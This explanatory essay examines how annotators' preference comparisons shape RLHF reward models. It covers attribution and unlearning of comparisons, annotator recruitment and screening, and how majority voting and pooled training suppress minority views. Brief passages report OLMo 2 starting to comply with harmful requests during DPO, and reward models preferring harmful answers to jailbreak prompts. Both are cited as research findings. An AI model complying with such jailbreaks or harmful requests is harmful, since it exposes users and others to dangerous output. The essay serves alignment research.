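# Unlearning annotators' preferences: who counts as the cause of a model's output, and whose values are kept

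## How annotators' choices shape a model and how they can be removed

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. It can then imitate almost anything in that text, including abuse and nonsense, so developers train it further on human judgments. Annotators, who are usually paid, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It strongly influences a chatbot's behavior, including what it refuses, how it phrases bad news, and which way it leans on divisive questions. Sometimes it also teaches a model something the developer did not want. The developer can then look for the annotators' choices responsible and make the model unlearn them, which means changing it to behave as if it had never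 been trained on those choices.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, carried out the whole procedure on small models. In one example, a user asks what to wear to a job interview at a relaxed coffee shop, where they still want to look professional. The tuned model recommended soft leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt. Liu and colleagues counted this answer as unsatisfactory because the clothes are too casual, and ran an algorithm that searches for the annotators' choices behind an answer. They print two of the choices it found. In one, a user wanted comfortable, casual pants for girls, and an annotator preferred an answer with leggings and flared pants to one with jeans, khakis and workout pants. In the other, a user could not afford a stylist before an interview, and the annotator preferred the answer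 that still recommended a stylist if the user's nicer clothes were worn out.

Liu and colleagues flagged 1,073 choices in this way, out of the 44,800 used to train one of their models, and unlearned them. This improved the model by their measure, which used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the model before RLHF. GPT-4 preferred its answers 68% of the time before the unlearning and 78.5% afterward. But the annotator who chose the leggings had not made a mistake, since leggings are a sensible answer to a question about casual pants. Liu and colleagues themselves describe that choice as good advice that misleads the model on a different prompt.

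### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference comparison records a prompt, two responses and which one an annotator preferred. No developer can collect enough comparisons to cover everything users will ask, so developers use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for how good a response is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as four steps: annotators judge responses; the developer merges the judgments wherever several annotators saw the same responses; the developer trains the reward model on the merged judgments; and the developer uses the reward model to train the language model.

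A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. If the reward model gives two responses the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the data are as probable as they can be under this formula. In practice it minimises $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, added up over all the comparisons.

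Suppose 100 annotators each compare the same two answers, A and B, to a moral question on which thoughtful people disagree. Eighty prefer A and twenty prefer B. Writing $g$ for the reward gap, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(g) = -80 \ln \sigma(g) - 20 \ln \sigma(-g)$$

Its slope is $100\,\sigma(g) - 80$, which is zero when $\sigma(g) = 0.8$. So the fitted reward gap is $\ln(80/20) = 1.386$, and the reward model reproduces the split among the annotators exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the best possible fit is the true reward.

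At the fitted gap, the two camps pull equally hard in opposite directions. Each of the eighty pushes the gap up with a force of 0.2, which is one minus the probability the formula already gives to their choice. Each of the twenty pushes it down with a force of 0.8, so both sides total 16. A single comparison from the minority therefore has four times the pull on the fit of a single comparison from the majority, even though the fitted gap favors the majority's choice. The gap of 1.386 also doesn't show that there were two camps, since a hundred people who all wavered and picked A four times out of five would produce the same number.

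A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score answers to all prompts, so a comparison about casual pants also shifts the scores of answers about interviews. This is presumably why leggings appeared in the coffee shop answer.

### From the reward model to the answers

The developer now tunes the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to a reference model, normally the same language model as it stood before this stage. The objective is

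$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty matters a great deal to annotators in the minority, because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, without it a 51 to 49 split among annotators would produce a model that always gives the majority's answer.

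With the price in place, the best tuned model has an exact form:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model, times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the derivation line by line. The main trick is that, after dividing by $\beta$ and rearranging, maximising the objective amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the tuned model and the right-hand side of this formula, apart from a term that tuning cannot change. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best the tuned model can do is to match the right-hand side.

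For the hundred annotators, let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference model give A and B half the time each. Only the gap between the scores matters, so we can set B's score to 0 and A's to 1.386. A then gets a weight of $0.5 \times e^{1.386} = 2$ and B a weight of $0.5 \times e^0 = 0.5$, which are 80% and 20% of the total. The model therefore gives B to one user in five, matching the share of annotators who preferred it. This match depends on both assumptions. A smaller $\beta$ magnifies the gap in the exponential, so A gets more than 80%, and a reference model that already favors one answer shifts the result toward that answer.

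The match may not be desirable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) remark in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. That seems clearly right for questions of fact. It applies less well to the moral question, because the twenty have not overlooked a settled truth there, but a developer might still dislike a model that takes different sides with different users.

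Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula to treat $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits the language model directly to the preference comparisons. In theory the optimum is the same, so the hundred annotators would again produce an 80–20 model.

According to Lambert, the annotator for most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods is now a strong language model rather than a person. For Olmo 3, an open model, the developers simply paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one and treated the large model's as preferred. Such data still change a model's values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through its training and found that safety-related values rose while the model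 was learning from example answers and fell during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, without training anything, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

### Finding the comparisons and taking them out

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, says that a developer who sees an unwanted change after preference training usually has to guess which of 260,000 preference pairs caused it. Attribution replaces the guess with an estimate of how an output would change if a given training example were missing or counted for more or less, as defined in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). An exact answer requires retraining the model without the example. Doing this for every pair would take too much computation, so most methods approximate the answer, often with an influence score for each example.

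How closely a training example resembles an output does not show whether the example helped cause that output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) therefore tests this directly by removing the 20, 50 or 100 examples that a method ranks highest for a sentence, training a fresh model on the rest, and checking whether the sentence has become less likely. The test covered only four sentences, which suggests how much computation it takes even on a small training set. Liu and colleagues used a check that needs less computation, taking the improvement in the model's answers after unlearning as evidence that they had found the right comparisons.

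Full retraining is also the standard for unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) states the requirement that an unlearned model's predictions be indistinguishable from those of a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining meets this requirement trivially but takes as much computation as the original training, so practical methods adjust the existing model instead. The paper shows that the methods needing the least computation, which use only the data to be forgotten, cannot guarantee this result when a model has gone through several stages of training, as nearly all chatbots have. If a developer deletes the twenty comparisons in favour of B, the unlearned model should match the one that would have come from asking only the other eighty people.

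Liu and colleagues were not trying to meet this standard. They decided against retraining partly because of the cost and partly because it would remove too much. The comparison about casual pants harms answers about interviews but may well improve answers about pants. They wanted to weaken the first effect and keep the second, so they changed the reward model, used it to tune the language model on the prompts it had answered badly, and kept the language model close to its old behaviour on the others.

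### Three reasons for deleting a comparison

Developers can use the same unlearning technique for quite different reasons. Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models, says society needs unlearning to honour a "right to be forgotten", remove sensitive or erroneous material, and disable unsafe behaviours. For preference comparisons, it helps to imagine going back to the annotator.

Some recorded preferences are ones the annotator would call mistakes. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. The preferred answer tells the user to check out "this page" without saying which page, and the rejected one names the seller site and its forums. It is hard to believe that anyone meant to choose the first answer. Such errors are common enough to be worth looking for. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via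 Influence Functions*, searched a public dataset for comparisons that seemed to reward length over quality, and had people recheck the hundred most suspicious. They judged 47 of these mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random hundred. They judged another 38 correct and 15 too close to call, so deleting all hundred would have removed more defensible judgments than wrong ones.

In other cases the annotator stands by the choice but still wants it removed. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and Yu and colleagues cite this right as one of the pressures behind unlearning research. A request to withdraw is an equally good reason to delete a comparison whether it favours A or B.

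In the remaining case, which is contested, the developer deletes a choice because of what it teaches the model, even though the annotator meant it, would make it again and has not asked to withdraw it. The leggings comparison is an example, and the twenty comparisons for B would be too if the developer decided that the model should stop giving that answer.

Removing a sincere preference can be hard to tell, from the outside, from correcting an error. Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, which began complying during DPO with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the comparisons that Goodfire's method flagged and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Label switching, which keeps the comparisons but reverses the recorded preferences, cut it by 78%. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the data contain systematically mislabelled pairs, but that doesn't follow. Deletion only stops training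 the model towards the behaviour, whereas label switching trains it in the other direction, so we would expect a larger drop even if every one of those preferences had been sincere. There may be excellent reasons to remove a sincere preference for complying with harmful requests, but they are different from the reasons for correcting a labelling error.

How much the difference matters depends on what annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators only extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to look at. A developer who sees them this way has "no reason at all not to overrule" them, and any choice the developer dislikes is a mistake. If annotators instead serve as evidence of what people think, or as representatives with some say of their own, the developer needs a further argument before deleting the twenty.

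## Who the annotators are and who is screened out

A developer can also exclude the twenty annotators who prefer B before training starts, by not hiring them. Nobody has to argue for this or even notice it, because an attribution search can't find a preference that never entered the dataset. How often this happens depends on how developers recruit and test annotators. The fullest public accounts date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic described the annotators who worked on their early assistants.

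### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the researchers found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and chose them with a test. Candidates marked which texts in a set were sensitive, which could mean toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political, and ranked model responses. The researchers had done both tasks themselves, and measured how often the candidates agreed with them. They also scored the candidates' written replies to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both the marking and the ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

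The aim was reasonable. OpenAI wanted people who would notice harmful text, including text that harms groups they don't belong to, and it could not legally hire by demographic group. But a test of agreement can't tell a careless candidate from a careful one who disagrees. Suppose that careful candidates agree with the researchers on 85% of items. Candidates who share the values of the twenty do so too, except on items that touch those values, where they agree only 15% of the time. If a fraction $f$ of the items is of that kind, their expected agreement is

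$$0.85(1-f) + 0.15f = 0.85 - 0.7f$$

This falls below 75% once $f$ exceeds one-seventh. If the test removes fifteen of the twenty, eighty choices for A and five for B remain. The fitted reward gap rises from 1.386 to $\ln(80/5) = 2.77$, and under the same assumptions the model gives B to 6% of users instead of 20%. The reward model fits its data perfectly in both cases.

The real effect depends on how many of OpenAI's test items were contested in this way, and one of OpenAI's results counts against a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them. The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3%. If the test had selected like-minded people, we would expect the screened group to agree more. This is weak evidence about moral views, though, because most of the prompts were everyday requests to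 write, rewrite or explain something.

Testing can also change the answers of people who pass. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because an honest one could cost them money. These annotators stay in the pool, but their own preferences are missing from the data. The incentive is probably widespread, since Munir and colleagues list past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other annotators as the usual grounds for choosing people. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes keeping only annotators who agree closely with experts. Selecting for agreement with experts suits the first role Coyne distinguishes, in which annotators extend the developer's own judgment.

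Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, did not filter annotators by agreement, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, as Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They read the conversations of the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, and added people from Upwork. They measured agreement between annotators and researchers only afterward, and found it was about 63%, where chance would give 50%.

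Bai and colleagues give a reason to distrust low agreement scores like that one. When they had annotators review each other's work, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement, because it was harder to say which response was better. An agreement threshold would therefore have been most likely to exclude the people supplying judgments about difficult questions.

Anthropic's researchers tried workers from outside the United States, thought from spot checks that their work was considerably worse, and went back to Americans without a systematic study. They chose annotators by their writing, which probably favors educated people. They also dropped every comparison in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference, which can help a minority as easily as hurt it. If 30 of the 80 people who chose A barely cared, while all 20 who chose B felt strongly, the remaining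 data would have 50 choices for A and 20 for B, and B's share would rise from 20% to 29%.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's regular annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Size of pool | about 40 | about 30 |
| Main grounds for selection | agreement with researchers, replies to sensitive prompts | amount and quality of writing |
| People who answered the survey | 19 | 28 |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | all based in the US |
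| White | 32% | 68% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% |

These percentages describe very few people; the 22% from Bangladesh are four annotators. Other annotator pools of the time were also skewed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports a survey of 21 of the annotators for an earlier OpenAI project, which found them more likely to be White and American. *LaMDA* (2022), on a Google chatbot, notes that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its annotators.

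A demographic table counts each annotator once, but a reward model learns from comparisons, so annotators who supply more of them can influence it more. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, or 6,400 comparisons in a dataset of 160,000. When Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke its models into bad behavior, about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). A minority preference may reach the reward model only if one of the busiest annotators holds it.

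### Whether a balanced pool protects a minority

One remedy is to recruit annotators who mirror the population. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends doing this with survey methods, by deciding which population the model should reflect, recruiting by quotas, and then reweighting the answers to correct any remaining imbalance.

How much demographic quotas help the 20% who prefer B depends on how closely preferences follow traits such as age or ethnicity. Suppose a group makes up 15% of the population, and 90% of the group prefers B but only 8% of everyone else does. B then has about 20% support overall but only 8% in a pool that leaves the group out, and quotas correct this. If B instead has 20% support both inside and outside the group, neither leaving the group out nor adding quotas changes B's share. In either case, a test of agreement with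 the researchers could remove B's supporters, even from a perfectly balanced pool.

The best evidence on which case is closer to reality comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which records who prefers what. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They drew samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how a model should behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models, two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".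 Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether the topics people raised were related to their gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace. They found that 11% of the relationships were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. The ranking of the 21 models also changed with the participants' location. One small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa.

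In a further experiment, which was closer to how a developer chooses annotators, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 Americans, had each group pick the model it liked best on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups. All-White groups picked models that suited the population as a whole slightly better, but suited people who were not White less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White groups.

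Other studies reviewed by Munir and colleagues also suggest that labels on particular subjects vary with annotators' demographics. Annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and women and men rate the safety of streets differently.

But PRISM also contains evidence that traits leave a lot unexplained. When Kirk and colleagues grouped very similar prompts, 84% of the groups had a mix of people at least as varied as a random draw would. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same thing still disagreed about the answers. Rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional shifts may be noise. The results on topics show what people ask about, not which answers they prefer.

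None of these findings directly measures how well someone's traits predict their choice between two answers, but they suggest that quotas are worth having, especially for subjects such as hate speech where experience differs sharply between groups. Quotas give no special protection to a minority preference that cuts across those groups, so its protection depends on the size of the pool and on a lenient test. Even a perfect pool would not make one model suit everyone. Among PRISM's American participants, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four.

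Everyone in PRISM speaks English and does paid online work, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated. Like InstructGPT, PRISM leaves out people whose views are common in a country but rare among its English-speaking online workers.

### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired, chose and trained its annotators. Nearly all the detail on annotators came from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI published nothing further on the subject for GPT-4 or its successors through GPT-5 (August 2025), where the survey ends. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain"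 projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference comparisons. Chalkidis found nothing about hiring for Gemma or Qwen.

Xu and colleagues write that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting information about their annotators after 2022. That date is slightly too early, since Meta's July 2023 report on Llama 2 still describes testing annotators on grammar, reading comprehension and answers on sensitive topics. However, the report does not give the number of annotators or their backgrounds, and the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Since 2023, journalists have reported that companies outsource much of the annotation work to poorer countries, which the companies' own documents do not acknowledge.

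Commercial secrecy is one likely reason for the silence. Chalkidis suggests others, including that technical reports now focus on reasoning and tool use, and that companies rely less on human comparisons than they used to.

Even the 2022 disclosures are not enough to show whose preferences a deletion would remove. OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed their annotators anonymously, which protected the annotators but means nobody can match a comparison to the background of the person who made it. If a developer flagged a thousand comparisons for removal, it could not tell from these surveys whether most came from, say, the four Bangladeshi annotators. PRISM makes this possible to check because Kirk and colleagues attached every rating to a pseudonymous profile, which they acknowledge leaves some risk to privacy.

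An auditor who cannot study the annotators can still study the data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from the philosophical literature. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Information seeking was the most common at 37%, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31%. Well-being and peace made up 6%, and justice together with human and animal rights made up 3%, or about 200 texts. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels, and it chose the right category in 84% of the cases that people checked. When they ran it on the whole dataset and two others, knowledge and information seeking dominated all three.

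In their audit, Obi and colleagues classified both the preferred and the rejected response of each comparison. If an annotator chose a fair answer over an unfair one, both texts could count toward justice. The 3% therefore measures how often the subject came up, and we can't conclude from it that the annotators cared little for justice. To learn what they favored, one would have to compare the preferred texts with the rejected ones.

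How often a subject comes up still matters for unlearning. Annotators wrote the prompts in this dataset, so the pool of annotators determined the questions as well as the answers. If only a few comparisons concern justice, each probably has more influence on how the reward model scores answers about it, and removing a small batch could erase much of what the model learned from people about justice.

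### When the annotator is a model

According to Chalkidis, Meta reported that most of Llama 3's training data came from models. Commonly, a language model reads two responses and chooses one, following principles the developer has written. Anthropic's principles for Claude, which it calls a constitution, borrow from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourage the model to consider non-Western perspectives.

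If one model makes all the choices, it is the only annotator. Its preferences come from its training text, the people whose choices shaped it earlier, and the developer's principles. If it always chooses A over B, the dataset contains no choices for B, however many people would choose B. Munir and colleagues warn of a loop in which models learn from data that earlier models approved, with less and less room for dissent. People often remain as checkers, but they tend to accept plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort, and with millions of items they can check only a small fraction.

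Olmo 3 used pairs of answers from a large and a small model, and the large model's answer was always treated as the better one. No model judged the answers, so the nearest thing to an annotator is the developer who chose that rule. The rule is sensible if the large model is simply more competent, but it has odd effects on the moral question with answers A and B.

Suppose the large model writes A with probability $p$ and the small one with probability $q$. Only pairs in which the two models give different answers bear on the choice between A and B. A wins such a pair with probability $p(1-q)$ and B wins with probability $(1-p)q$, so the fitted reward gap is

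$$g = \ln\frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the large model writes A 80% of the time and the small model 50%, the gap is 1.386, the same as with the hundred annotators. If both write A 80% of the time, the gap is zero and the data contain no preference. If the small model writes A 95% of the time, the gap is −1.56, so training pushes toward B even though both models usually answer A. The comparisons record how the two models differ, which need not match anyone's values. This might help explain why safety-related values fell during this stage of Olmo 3's training, if the small model was more cautious than the large one on some prompts.

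A developer who dislikes the effect of such a pair has no annotator to ask whether the choice was a mistake. Deleting the pair overrides nobody's sincere preference, but it also does nothing for the twenty, whom nobody asked.

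## What happens to disagreement when judgments are combined

Even when a developer asks the twenty, it has to combine their choices with those of the eighty. Many developers show the same pair of responses to several annotators and keep a single merged answer. The merging rule can weaken or remove a minority preference before anyone searches for data to unlearn. How much that matters depends on why the annotators disagreed.

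### Four reasons for disagreement

Annotators may disagree because one of them misclicked or read too quickly. The instructions may have been unclear, so one annotator judged helpfulness while another judged safety. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that each response answers a different reasonable reading of it. Or the annotators may have understood everything the same way but cared about different things.

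A majority vote is a sensible remedy when annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. If the instructions were unclear, the remedy is to improve them, and if the prompt was ambiguous, it may be to have the model ask what the user meant. But if the annotators' values differ, outvoting the minority is a decision about whose values the model learns.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, classifies both errors and preferences as facts about the annotator. Its distinction between random and systematic variation is more useful here, because a slip is random and is little help in predicting the same person's next choice, whereas a difference in values should turn up again.

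Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where three to five people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset came from underspecified prompts, such as a request to pretend to be a database server, where one response described the server and the other responded as if it were the server. In MultiPref, 16% concerned safety, such as whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet. Mistakes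 in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If someone misclicks on a pair in which one response is much longer, the result looks like a disagreement about length. They therefore measured how often a sensible reason for disagreeing was available, which is an upper limit on how often it was the real reason.

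A dataset with one label per item can't show which of the four causes led to a choice of B. Several labels per item reveal the split, but neither the split nor the reward gap of 1.386 shows whether there are two camps. Asking everyone a second, equivalent question can show this. If twenty of the hundred always prefer B, 20% choose B both times and nobody switches. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake one time in five, only 4% choose B both times and 32% switch. The check works only if the developer has recorded who made each choice.

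Few datasets show which annotators disagreed. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail that a dataset can offer. The most common is the merged label alone. Some datasets give the share of annotators who chose each label, and others list every annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, which lets a researcher see whether the same people keep dissenting. A few add the annotators' backgrounds, which can show whether the dissenters have something in common. According to Xu and colleagues, the best-known public preference datasets have either one annotator per comparison or one merged label. HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores and left out the comparisons with the most disagreement. Its creators later added the individual scores.

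### What each rule keeps

To see what the rules do, suppose a developer has many questions like the moral one, where 80% of people prefer a type A answer and 20% prefer type B. The developer shows each question to three annotators chosen at random. The last two columns below give B's share of the tuned model's answers if, as before, the reference model gives A and B equally often, and if the reward model treats all these questions alike.

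| Rule | Questions kept | B in the training data | B in the answers, β = 1 | B in the answers, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every choice | all | 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Keep one random annotator's choice | all | 20% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Majority vote | all | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Keep only unanimous questions | 52% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

Under a majority vote, B wins a question only if at least two of its three annotators prefer B, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$. Collecting more judgments per question is normally a mark of careful work, but here it removes more of the minority's preferences. With five annotators per question, B wins 5.8% of the questions, and if all hundred annotators vote on every question, it wins none.

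Keeping only the questions on which all three annotators agree reduces B's share even further. All three prefer B on 0.8% of the questions and A on 51.2%, so nearly all the remaining questions favor A.

The last column shows the effect of tuning. In the best tuned model, the odds between the two answers are the annotators' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At β = 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so the model gives A 94% of the time. The minority's share drops from 20% to 6% even though the developer kept every choice.

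If annotators score each response, the developer can average the scores, which gives strong preferences more weight. Suppose eighty of a hundred annotators give response A a 4 out of 5 and response B a 3, while the other twenty give A a 1 and B a 5. Both responses then tie at 3.4, even though four in five annotators prefer A. If the twenty had scored A and B closer together, A would have won.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured whose labels majority voting drops. In three datasets of texts labelled for hate speech, sentiment or emotions, they compared each annotator's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Nearly all annotators agreed with the majority to about the same degree on whether a text expressed joy. But for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, as did about a third of the 1,481 annotators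 who labelled sentiment.

Some of these people may have been careless. But in the sentiment data, which recorded annotators' backgrounds, Black annotators agreed with the majority less than White annotators did (0.37 versus 0.42 on average). Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.27. So majority voting appears to drop the views of particular individuals much more than those of particular demographic groups, which fits the earlier evidence that traits leave much of people's preferences unexplained.

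Keeping every label doesn't guarantee that a real reward model will learn the split, either. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. Training on every label made the models less decisive. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on every label gave its favored response an average probability of 67%, compared with 79% for the model trained on majority labels. But with either kind of training, the models were about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs that did not. A likely reason is that a reward model has to predict from the text alone which responses will divide people, and four labels per pair provide little information about this. The exact match between annotators and model in the table is therefore a best case.

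### Pooled training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled choices is a voting rule, though the developer may not think of it as one. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is. With hidden context, the standard training method ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives.

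The main idea of the proof is short. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share who prefer response $i$ to response $j$. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss is zero for every response's score, which requires

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for response $i$, and the right side is the number that response actually won. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

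With two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it can be different. Suppose sixty people rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B loses to A, but everyone prefers it to C. The average shares are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B comes first. Solving the equation gives scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. At β = 1, with a reference model that gives each response equally often, the tuned model gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, even though 60% of people ranked A first and nobody ranked C first.

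*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this is a long-known weakness of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. In this example the weakness helps the minority, whose favorite wins because the majority likes it second best. It could even help the twenty. If we add four poor answers that everyone ranks below B, and the twenty rank A last, B's average share is 84% and A's is 80%. The result depends on which other answers the developer included, which seems a poor reason for a model to favor either side. It also shows that the comparison with elections is loose, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write countless answers and developers keep changing the model as they collect comparisons.

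The Borda count also rewards insincere voting. If the sixty falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 40% and A would win. An annotator who understood the training could therefore gain by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the loss to the minority is more serious. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and the developer asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for it. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it, and annoys each of the others enough to lose them 1 point. Mentioning the grants then gains 1.2 points per student on average, yet four out of five students choose against it. The comparisons don't record how much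 anyone cares, and the paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Hidden context can come from annotators' instructions as well as their values. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons 52%, and one trained on both 25%, a compromise that no annotator had been asked to make.

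### Comparing the rules on real ratings

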